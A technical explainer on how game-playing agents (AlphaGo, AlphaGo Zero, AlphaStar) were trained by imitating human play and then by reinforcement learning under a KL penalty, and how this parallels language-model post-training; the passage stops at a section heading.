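# Imitate first, then optimize: game-playing agents as forerunners of language model post-training

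## Imitation, reward and the penalty that links them

Several of the artificial agents that reached expert level at complex games from 2016 onward were trained in two stages. Their developers first trained a neural network on records of human games to predict what the players did, then let it play and adjusted it to win more often. The best-known case is AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2016. For some later agents, which played the video game StarCraft II and the board game Diplomacy, developers added a penalty for drifting away from human play. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work in a similar order. They train a network to predict human-written text, then adjust it so that its answers score better with human judges or pass automatic checks, often with the same kind of penalty for drifting.

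This similarity raises the question of how well the game results predicted what would happen with language models, including the gains in ability, the tricks that raise a score without serving the goal, and the loss of humanlike behavior. Answering it requires a few terms and one formula.

### Copying people and learning from reward

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In Go, the situation is the board position and the actions are the legal moves. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). Behavior cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from people. It produces an imitation policy by adjusting the policy to make the actions people took in recorded situations as probable as possible.

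To compare two policies, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same actions,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) ).

This is the average, over actions drawn from P, of the logarithm of the action's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are the same, and swapping them generally changes its value. Behavior cloning itself minimizes a KL divergence, with the human distribution first and the policy second. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows this for language models.

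An imitation policy tends to perform worse than the people it copies, partly because its own errors lead it into situations that the records do not cover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds this effect. If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations an expert meets, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, and on some problems the excess does grow quadratically. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent. The paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, has the expert supply the correct actions for the situations the learner reached, and retrains on all the data gathered so far. This requires an expert who can be consulted during training, so an archive of old games is not enough.

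It is less clear how often the worst case occurs. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes errors as compounding more mildly when actions are discrete, like game moves and tokens, and potentially exponentially in continuous control, such as robotics. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that behavior cloning got markedly worse in simulated walking tasks as episodes grew from 50 to 450 steps. It suggests that this happened mainly because the policy could not represent the expert's behavior, and less because of a shortage of data.

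Imitation limits how well an agent can play, even when it copies perfectly. Demonstrations contain mistakes, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that perfect imitation reproduces them. Behavior cloning can distinguish a brilliant move from a blunder only by how often each appears in the demonstrations.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy acts, each attempt earns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions behind high rewards more likely. Since the policy practices in the situations it reaches, it can also correct the drift that hurts a policy trained only to imitate. RL is weakest at the start of training. If a task gives a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, a random policy succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it has practically nothing to learn from. A policy that copies people well enough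 to choose correctly 80% of the time succeeds about once in 87. Some tasks are easier to start on, such as a two-player game against a copy of itself, where even a beginner wins about half the games that aren't drawn. But the problem does occur in practice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related fields, cites tasks that policies solved by learning from human demonstrations while the RL methods in the same comparison failed.

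### The penalized objective and its optimum

Developers can start RL from the imitation policy and leave it at that. They can also keep the imitation policy in the objective, as an anchor. Write p for the imitation policy, π for the new policy and r(a) for the reward of action a. The objective is to choose π so as to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ p).

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, and its weight λ sets how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from p. Language-model papers usually call this weight β.

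The maximum has an exact form, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to one, so add a Lagrange multiplier μ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to π(a) and set the result to zero:

r(a) − λ · ( log( π(a) / p(a) ) + 1 ) − μ = 0.

Solving for the logarithm gives log( π(a) / p(a) ) = r(a)/λ plus a constant that is the same for every action. Exponentiate, and let the constant make the probabilities sum to one:

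q(a) = p(a) · exp( r(a)/λ ) / Z, where Z = Σ p(a) · exp( r(a)/λ ).

So the best new policy is the imitation policy with each probability multiplied by the exponential of reward over λ, then rescaled to sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) derives the same result without calculus by rewriting the objective as J(π) = λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ q), where q is this best policy and Z is the constant used to rescale it. The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals q.

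*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) relates this formula to maximum-entropy methods, KL control and path-integral control, which are branches of control theory and RL with their own literature. The formula did not originate in work on games or chatbots, so two later groups of engineers could have arrived at the same penalty without reading each other's work. piKL, a planning method for Diplomacy, uses the formula at each decision.

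### Three actions, four policies

For example, people facing a decision with three actions might choose A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%. The rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so the less common choices earn more.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL(π ‖ p), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 0 |
| λ = 10 | 0.675 | 0.266 | 0.059 | 0.38 | 0.002 |
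| λ = 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| λ = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.91 | 2.5 |

At λ = 10 the policy is still almost the same as the human one. At λ = 1 the expected reward has more than doubled, and A is still narrowly the most likely choice. Always choosing C at λ = 1 would raise the reward to 2 but incur a penalty of 3.0 nats, leaving an objective of −1.0, which is worse than the 0.35 from keeping the human policy. At λ = 0.25 the policy almost never chooses A, the human favorite.

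The change is abrupt because λ is inside an exponential. One extra point of reward multiplies an action's odds by 1.1 at λ = 10, by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by 55 at λ = 0.25. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) infer from the same ratio that two actions with equal rewards keep their relative odds from imitation at every λ. So if a check only marks answers right or wrong, weakening the penalty doesn't make a rare right answer more likely relative to a common right one.

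An action that the imitation policy never takes keeps a probability of zero however large its reward, because its new probability is zero times an exponential. Giving it any other probability would make the KL divergence infinite. Neural networks seldom output an exact zero, but Zhao points out that whole sequences can have astronomically small probabilities, which has nearly the same effect in practice. An action with an imitation probability of one in a million needs a reward advantage of λ · log(700,000), or about 13.5 at λ = 1, to become as probable as A.

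The policy also can't learn from the reward for an action it never samples during training. Fan concludes that supervised training is practically unavoidable before using methods that reweight sampled outputs by their reward. The imitation policy therefore provides the starting point, and the penalty limits how far training can move the policy from it.

### Imitation as prior, reward as evidence

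The optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a posterior is proportional to a prior times the likelihood of the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the optimum as an actual posterior. The imitation policy is the prior, a belief about which outputs are plausible before the reward is considered, and the factor exp(r/λ) serves as the likelihood. RL with the penalty then approximates the posterior.

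In the three-action example, subtracting 2 from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged because constants cancel in Z. At λ = 1 the exponentials are then 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and 1 for C, and each can stand for the probability that the action counts as good. Drawing actions from the imitation policy and keeping each draw with that probability yields 40.0% A, 38.9% B and 21.1% C, the same policy as in the table. Filtering samples from a copy of human behavior and training the copy under a KL penalty can therefore have the same target distribution.

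Korbak and colleagues use this to explain what goes wrong without the penalty. Pure reward maximization puts all probability on the single best output, or only on those tied for best. They call this distribution collapse, and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak also writes the penalty as a term added to the reward, λ log p(a) − λ log π(a). The first part favors outputs to which the original model assigns high probability, which keeps the text fluent. The second favors outputs that the new policy does not already produce often, which keeps the text varied.

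Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that RL is the wrong framework for adjusting language models, because matching a target distribution is what prevents collapse. That argument is persuasive for text, where many answers may be acceptable and a model that always gave the same one would be poor. It has less force in a game like chess, where a player who cares only about winning loses nothing by always choosing the best move. The Bayesian reading also requires the developer to choose λ, and so to decide how much a point of reward counts as evidence, whereas the strength of ordinary evidence is not chosen. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on such settings.

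### What changes when the order is reversed

The penalty above is KL(π ‖ p), which machine-learning papers often call the reverse KL. It averages over what the new policy does, so it is large when the policy does things that people rarely do. The other order, KL(p ‖ π), averages over what people do, so it is large when the new policy rarely does something that people do often. For the λ = 0.25 policy in the table, KL(π ‖ p) is 2.5 nats and KL(p ‖ π) is 3.7 nats.

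Putting the reversed divergence into the objective yields a different optimum. The appendix of *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives it as

π(a) = λ · p(a) / ( c − r(a) ),

where c is a constant, above the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential is gone. For the three actions at λ = 0.25, the result is about 0.087, 0.062 and 0.852. C still dominates, but A keeps twenty times the probability it had under the usual order, and even ranks above B, which pays more. The rule for unseen actions flips too. Add a fourth action with reward 3 that no human ever chose. The usual penalty excludes it at every λ, while the reversed one at λ = 1 gives it a probability of 0.59. In exchange, the reversed penalty never lets the policy drop an action that people do use.

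GX-Chen and colleagues show, with proofs and experiments, that how varied a policy is in penalized RL depends mainly on λ and on how the rewards compare with the imitation probabilities. The order determines which family of optimal policies is available. The common rule of thumb, which calls the reversed order "mass-covering" and the usual order "mode-seeking", is therefore a poor guide to variety here. The 0.852 on C is consistent with this, since both orders produce a concentrated policy once λ is small compared with the gaps in reward. In one small test on mathematics training, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results from the usual order, probably because the reversed one kept the model's choices more random than the task required.

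### How a language model is made

Developers first pretrain a network on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting it to predict each token from those before it. This is behavior cloning at scale, except that the network imitates writers instead of game players. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then produced unrelated text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

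The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, is more behavior cloning, on a much smaller set of good answers to instructions. Reinforcement learning follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward can instead come from an automatic check, such as a matching answer in mathematics or a passed test in programming. This is called a verifiable reward. According to Fan, the standard penalized objective is the same in both cases, and only the source of r differs. In RLHF the anchor is usually the fine-tuned model. Nobody can list every possible answer and compute the optimum directly, so practical algorithms sample answers and approach it step by step.

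| Part | Game agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Position, or what the player can see | Prompt and text so far |
| Action | Move or order | Token, or a whole answer |
| Human record | Archived games | Web text, then written demonstrations |
| Imitation policy | Network that predicts human moves | Pretrained model, then fine-tuned model |
| Reward | Result under the rules | Reward model's score, or an automatic check |
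| New situations | Opponents' replies, often from copies of the agent | Prompts, and replies from users or tools |

Some rows match better than others. Archived games show people attempting the same task the agent will face, but most web text is not an attempt to answer anyone's question, so the language model needs a second round of imitation. The reward row matches even less well. Winning is the actual goal in Go, whereas a high score from a reward model only predicts what people would prefer. That prediction can be wrong, and is most likely to be wrong for answers unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

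## AlphaGo: human games first, then self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the one who controls more territory wins. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. The strongest programs before AlphaGo played at the level of strong amateurs. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating many games that could follow it. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had defeated a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap.

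*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo. DeepMind trained a network to imitate human moves and improved a copy of it through self-play. It then used the improved copy's games to train another network to estimate who is winning. During a match, a tree search drew on these parts to choose each move.

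### Imitating strong amateurs

The imitation policy was a 13-layer convolutional network, a design from image recognition. It processed the board much like a picture and output a probability for each legal move. It learned from about 30 million positions in 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the server's top ranks. Training took around three weeks on 50 graphics processors. The move the network rated most likely matched the human's move in 57.0% of positions kept out of training. The best figure from any other research group was 44.4%.

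Strong players often disagree about the best move, so even an expert would score far below 100%. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave the same kind of test to a co-author, a 6-dan player, who predicted 52% of the moves. Their network predicted 55%, and the human's move was among its ten most likely moves 94% of the time. Because their records included weaker players, they also gave the network the rank of whoever was moving, which let them choose which players it imitated. When set to imitate a 9-dan, it won 68% of its games against a fixed opponent, compared with 49% when set to imitate a 1-dan.

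In matches, AlphaGo used a faster imitation network instead of its most accurate one. The most accurate network was larger and averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board. It predicted 57.0% of human moves correctly and took 55 milliseconds per position, while the match version predicted 55.4% and took 5 milliseconds. The more accurate network won 69% of games against the match version when both chose moves without search, but only 5% when each guided a search under the same time limit, because it was too slow.

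### Learning from wins and losses

For the next stage, DeepMind copied the imitation policy's weights into a new network and let it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Varying the opponent kept the policy from specializing in beating its latest version. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing before the end of the game. The weights then changed according to a policy gradient:

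change in weights ∝ Σ z · ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂(weights).

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of playing move a in position s, z is the result of the game, and the sum runs over the moves the policy made. The update makes all of those moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. A blunder in a won game therefore gets undeserved credit, but these errors in credit tend to average out over many games. This stage used 1.28 million games and took one day.

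The formula has no term for human play, so λ in the penalized objective is zero. The human games determined where training started, and the imitation policy was the first opponent, but the new policy could move as far from human play as winning required. AlphaGo therefore had the two training stages but not the KL penalty that later agents and language models used. It needed a penalty less than a chatbot does, because its reward was for winning, which was the actual goal.

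The RL policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy. It also played Pachi, an open-source program that ranked as a 2-dan amateur and simulated 100,000 games before each move. The RL policy used no search and won 85% of their games. The previous best supervised network, from Maddison and colleagues, had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

The rise from 11% to 85% overstates what RL contributed, because imitation had also improved. In the paper's tournament, AlphaGo's imitation policy, playing without search, won 55% of its games against Pachi, which ran 400,000 simulations per move. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) reports a 73% win rate against a slightly newer Pachi at 100,000 simulations, using a network trained only by imitation to predict the next three moves instead of one.

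The games between AlphaGo's two policies are a better guide. Winning 80% of games corresponds to a lead of about 240 points on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into rating points. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with roughly one amateur dan rank. By that measure, a day of self-play made the network about one rank stronger than it was after learning from human games.

### Judging positions and searching

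The value network takes a position and predicts the winner. DeepMind first tried training it on complete human games, but it memorized their results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so a large set of positions can contain few independent examples.

The researchers therefore generated 30 million new games. In each, the imitation policy played up to a random point, one random legal move followed, and the RL policy played both sides to the end. From each game, only the position after the random move went into the training set, along with the game's result. The imitation policy thus helped supply varied positions, and play by the stronger RL policy indicated who should win from them. The error fell to 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions.

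The search builds a tree of possible continuations. In each simulation it moves down the tree by choosing the move with the highest Q(a) + u(a). Q(a) is the average evaluation from earlier simulations that tried the move, and u(a) is a bonus for moves that the policy network considers likely:

u(a) = c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose two moves look equally good so far, and the policy network gives one a probability of 0.40 and the other 0.01. The search will try the first about 39 times before the two bonuses are equal. It may therefore run out of time before trying a good move that has a very low probability.

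On reaching a new position, the search averages the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a game played quickly to the end by a much simpler policy. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move that the search tried most often. DeepMind measured each part's contribution by removing it, with five seconds per move:

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
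| Search with value network and rollouts, simple policy in place of the network | 2,077 |
| Search with policy and value networks, no rollouts | 2,177 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts, no value network | 2,416 |
| Search with all three | 2,890 |

Adding search and evaluation to the policy network raised the rating by nearly 1,400 points, far more than self-play did. The policy network still mattered, since replacing it with the simple policy lowered the rating by about 800 points.

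### The weaker policy was the better guide

All of these versions used the policy network that imitated people. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better with it than with the RL policy, although the RL policy was clearly the stronger player on its own. The value network, however, worked better when they derived it from the RL policy's games than from the imitation policy's.

They suggest that people choose a diverse set of promising moves, whereas RL optimizes for the single best one. They introduce this explanation with "presumably" and do not test it.

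The formula for the bonus makes it plausible. A player without search has to commit to its first choice, so it benefits from concentrating probability on the move most likely to win. A search can examine several candidates and correct a wrong first impression, but only if the right move has enough probability for the search to explore it. The policy gradient rewards winning and gives no credit for keeping good alternatives likely. A value network, by contrast, should estimate who would win with good play from both sides, so it benefits from games in which the players make fewer mistakes.

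Tian and Zhu's search did better when it considered fewer of the imitation network's top moves. It beat the same network without search in 85% of games when limited to the top 20 moves, and in 92% when limited to the top three. However, the shorter list sometimes left out a local move needed to save or kill a group of stones. A useful policy network has to rule out most moves but keep the important one, and human game records appear to teach that well. Later researchers showed that this kind of search approximately solves an optimization problem with a penalty on KL divergence from the policy network. A similar question of how much variety to allow arises when a language model gets many attempts at one problem.

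### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's 2017 paper *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, presented AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without human games. It started with random weights and the rules of Go. A single network output both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. For every move in self-play, a tree search ran 1,600 simulations guided by the network. Training then adjusted the network to predict the share of simulations each move had received and the game's winner, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

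Training on the first of these targets is imitation learning with a search in place of the human expert. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same method for Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board. They note that it resembles DAgger. The search can analyze any position the learner reaches, and it improves as the network does, so the learner continues to have better moves to learn from.

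Anthony and colleagues compared this method with AlphaGo's policy gradient, starting both from the same network. Training on search results produced stronger policies sooner and with less variation between runs. In another test, they trained one network on the move the search chose and a second on how often the search tried each move. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. AlphaGo Zero also learned from how often the search tried each move, which preserves information about the next-best moves. This may be why its self-taught policy could guide a search well when AlphaGo's RL policy could not. If so, AlphaGo's problem came from rewarding only wins and losses, and would not apply to every policy trained through self-play.

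After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Dropping human data was only one of the changes. The network design was also new, and when Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same games, the new one was about 1,200 Elo points stronger than the old one.

They therefore ran a closer comparison, training a network of the same design to predict the human moves in the KGS records. This network played better at first, but the self-taught network overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves. On a separate set of professional games, its top choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, reached 51.3%.

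The gap in human-likeness is small for a network that had never seen a human game. Good moves in Go are often the ones professionals play, so a network that learns to win also learns much of how humans play. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered common corner sequences and later preferred variations that were new to professionals. Human beginners learn ladders, a type of long capturing sequence, early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in its training.

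A match between AlphaGo Master and the larger version of AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence about the effect of human data. Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, used the same algorithm and network design as Zero but started from human games. Zero won 89 of the 100 games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the new method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The match does show that superhuman play didn't require human games. It can't show that starting from them held Master back, because Master also used hand-designed input features and rollouts.

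### Why Go could do without human games

Go's rules are complete and simple to program, so AlphaGo Zero could compute the position that would follow from any sequence of moves and score any finished game without human help. Even random games end with a winner, so training had a usable reward from the start. Self-play supplied opponents that improved at the same pace as the learner. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that self-play works only where competition between agents generates the data needed for the task.

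Go is also a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and both players see the whole board. In such games, every position has a best achievable result that doesn't depend on how people usually play. An agent that gets closer to optimal play can therefore be hard for people to beat without knowing anything about human habits. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied nearly the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, which share these properties. DeepMind's program AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, and found the 12 most popular human openings on its own.

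Human games still offered a faster start, but DeepMind used more computation instead. Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as their Hex program. Developers of some language models later skipped written demonstrations when answers could be checked automatically, but they still began with a model pretrained on human text. *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (2020) suggests that human knowledge may still be useful in games that an agent can learn from scratch, such as Go, and describes it as essential in StarCraft.

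## AlphaStar: a penalty for leaving human play

StarCraft II lacks most of the features that let AlphaGo Zero learn Go without human games. Two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Both players act at the same time, and each can see enemy units only when they are within view of their own. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first program to reach Grandmaster, the highest league of human players, in the full game. DeepMind trained it on human games and then by RL, as it had done with AlphaGo, but this time it also penalized the agent throughout the RL stage for departing from human play.

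### Why StarCraft needed human games

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. An action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. The network chose these parts one after another, much as a language model produces a sentence token by token. A game took about ten minutes and thousands of actions, and the result came only at the end. Random moves in Go still produce a winner, but a StarCraft player who acts at random will hardly ever build a working army.

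Exploration stays difficult after an agent has learned to play. If an agent has learned to build and control only ground units, it will use aircraft badly the first time it builds them and probably lose, so RL will make it less likely to build them again. To find a good air strategy by chance, it would have to choose the right sequence of actions over thousands of steps. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post that accompanied the paper, a system without prior knowledge has "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies, even with strong self-play.

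Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaStar did not use tree search. It played the action its policy network selected, so the policy had to be good enough to win on its own.

### The imitation stage

DeepMind started from 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, those with a Match Making Rating (the game's counterpart to Elo) above 3,500. For each race, the team trained a network to predict every action from what the player had seen and done so far. It then fine-tuned the networks on 16,000 winning replays by players rated above 6,200. In matches between two Protoss players, fine-tuning raised the win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96%.

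Against people, the fine-tuned agents earned an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players. The players whose games were used for fine-tuning were rated above 6,200. Under the game's rating formula, a player rated 6,200 should beat one rated 3,699 almost every time. Small errors that compound over a game may explain part of this gap.

Imitation did not use all the useful information in the replays. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) applied offline RL, which learns from recorded games and their results without playing new ones. The resulting agent won 90% of its games against AlphaStar's imitation agent.

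The skill of the recorded players can matter more than the number of games. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes StarCraft Commander, an agent that the Beijing company inspir.ai trained in the same two stages with far less computation. Its developers trained imitation networks on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 replays. At their peak, all three won slightly over 70% of games against the elite bot. A network trained on 17,173 replays from stronger players peaked at about 85%. The largest set gave better results only after the developers doubled the batch size, the amount of data used for each update.

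### Four uses of human data during RL

In the RL stage, AlphaStar's agents received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each agent started from the imitation policy's weights, as AlphaGo's RL policy had. With only this reward and initialization, λ would again have been zero.

DeepMind added a KL penalty that penalized the agent for diverging from the frozen imitation policy throughout the training run. Vinyals and colleagues do not specify in the article the order of the two policies in the divergence.

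Human games also supplied strategies for the agents to follow. The researchers extracted a summary, called the statistic z, from each replay. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. The network received z as an extra input during imitation, so a single network could play many strategies. The researchers blanked out z 10% of the time so the network could also play without it.

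During RL, the main agents received a z drawn at random from the human replays and earned extra rewards, called pseudo-rewards, for following it. The pseudo-reward for the build order depended on the edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. The pseudo-rewards for the rest of z depended on the Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ. Each pseudo-reward was active only 25% of the time. AlphaStar played its matches against people without a z and chose its own strategy.

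The fourth use concerned AlphaStar's training opponents. An agent that trains only against itself can cycle through the same strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. DeepMind therefore kept frozen copies of earlier agents in a "league", which grew to almost 900 players. The league's three main agents, one per race, trained to beat all the other players. Its nine exploiters trained to find weaknesses either in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

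AlphaStar reset its exploiters to the imitation policy's weights during training, but never its main agents. An exploiter that targeted the main agents was reset once it beat all three in more than 70% of games, or when it ran out of time. The other exploiters had a 25% chance of being reset at similar points. Each new attack could therefore start from the range of strategies that people use, rather than from the previous attack's specialized strategy.

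This scheme requires a lot of computation. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) calculate that AlphaStar's exploiters restarted every one to two days on average and still caught up with main agents that had trained for weeks. When they tried the same arrangement with fewer processors, their exploiters could hardly catch up, and the strategies in their league became much less varied within five days. They then added exploiters that started from imitation policies fine-tuned on particular human strategies, and used a heavier penalty to keep those exploiters close to their starting points.

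### Ratings against people

After 44 days of league training, DeepMind tested the main agents anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The agents saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in any five-second period.

| Agent | Terran | Protoss | Zerg | Share of players below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3,947 | 3,607 | 3,544 | 84% |
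| After league training | 6,048 | 6,275 | 5,835 | 99.8% |

RL added about 2,350 points on average. It mattered more in AlphaStar than in AlphaGo, where search provided most of the strength beyond imitation. It also ran for 44 days, compared with one day in AlphaGo.

The final agents were at the level of professionals but did not clearly surpass them. Dario Wünsch, a professional player and co-author of the paper, had a rating of 6,336. Each agent played only 30 games at this final stage, against opponents who did not know they were playing AlphaStar, so the ratings don't show how an agent would do against someone who had studied its weaknesses.

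### What each use contributed

To separate the effects of human data, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments that added one use at a time:

| Training | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL from the imitation policy's weights | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus the statistic z | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, the game's "very easy" bot 418 and its elite bot 603. RL without human data therefore ended up below the "very easy" bot, the weakest one that acts. The same rating gap means a smaller advantage here than in AlphaGo's ratings. The paper gives two approximate formulas for converting rating gaps into win rates. Depending on the formula, an 84-point lead means winning 55% or 58% of games, and a 380-point lead means winning 72% or 83%.

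In the table, starting RL from the imitation policy without the penalty gained only 84 points over imitation alone. Adding the penalty gained another 380.

With a limited number of games, an agent penalized for leaving human play won more often than one trained only to win. In theory, the best policy with a penalty can never earn more reward than the best policy without one, but that assumes perfect optimization, and RL in StarCraft stops well short of it. The penalty affected which strategies the agent kept trying, and so what it had a chance to learn.

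The experiments covered only one map and one matchup, Protoss against Protoss, and stopped after 10¹⁰ steps. At the full run's speed of about 50,000 steps per second, that is a little over two days of training, while the full run lasted 44 days. With longer training, an agent without human data might improve, and the benefit of the penalty might shrink or grow.

The researchers also added the uses of human data in only one order, so the results don't measure the value of the penalty without human starting weights, or of z without the penalty. These tests included no exploiters, so the value of restarting them from the imitation policy remains unknown. In a separate test, adding both kinds of exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

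The ratings also depend on the test opponents, which came from training runs that had used human data. Seventeen of these opponents had learned specific strategies, such as an early attack with cannons, and an agent with a narrow repertoire would struggle against such a mixed group. The ratings therefore partly reflect breadth, which the penalty was supposed to preserve. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so it is precise for that agent, but it gives little indication of how much a second training run would differ.

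### Exploration and diversity

Vinyals and colleagues say they used human data "to aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity". DeepMind explains in its post that plain RL concentrates on the strategies that are easiest to improve. The neglected ones then look worse and worse because the agent has stopped practicing them.

A made-up example shows how a penalty can interrupt this cycle. Suppose people choose a ground strategy in 90% of games and an air strategy in 10%, and the imitation policy does the same. At first the agent wins 60% of its ground games and 40% of its air games, for average rewards of 0.2 and −0.2. If each strategy counts as a single action and λ is 0.4, the optimal policy under the usual penalty still plays the air strategy in about 4% of games. Without a penalty, it never does. If practice in those few games raises the air strategy's win rate to 70%, the optimal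 policy under the penalty then plays it in about 15% of games. An agent without the penalty would now do best to play the air strategy every time, but it would never discover this because it had stopped playing that strategy.

The reversed order, KL(p ‖ π), suits this purpose especially well. The usual order also works, as the example shows, but it lets rarer choices lose probability faster when their rewards are low.

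Another AlphaStar experiment fits the idea that RL tends to narrow an agent's play. Removing the limit on actions per minute lowered the test rating from 1,540 to 1,392, although the agent could now do more. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that it may have focused on fine control of units instead of learning diverse strategies. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' exploiters had great trouble learning the reaper rush, an early attack common among human players, from wins and losses alone. They did much better with rewards for following a human z.

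The AlphaStar paper cites two 2015 papers for the penalty, *Policy Distillation* and *Actor-Mimic*. Distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, the "teacher". In AlphaStar the teacher was the imitation policy. Because the agent was also learning to win, it matched the teacher only partly. Language model researchers drew on different work for their KL penalty.

A penalty of this kind can help even when the anchor isn't human. In *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025), drones learned without human demonstrations, and the anchor was an earlier version of their own policy. With no penalty (λ = 0), the new policy won almost no games. At 0.0001, some versions won more than half, and at 0.01 performance quickly collapsed. The paper attributes the first failure to the sparse signal from results alone, and the collapse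 to a heavy penalty that kept the policy from adapting. Some of AlphaStar's 380 points may therefore have come from a steady signal at every step rather than from the anchor's human strategies.

### Did the penalty hold AlphaStar back?

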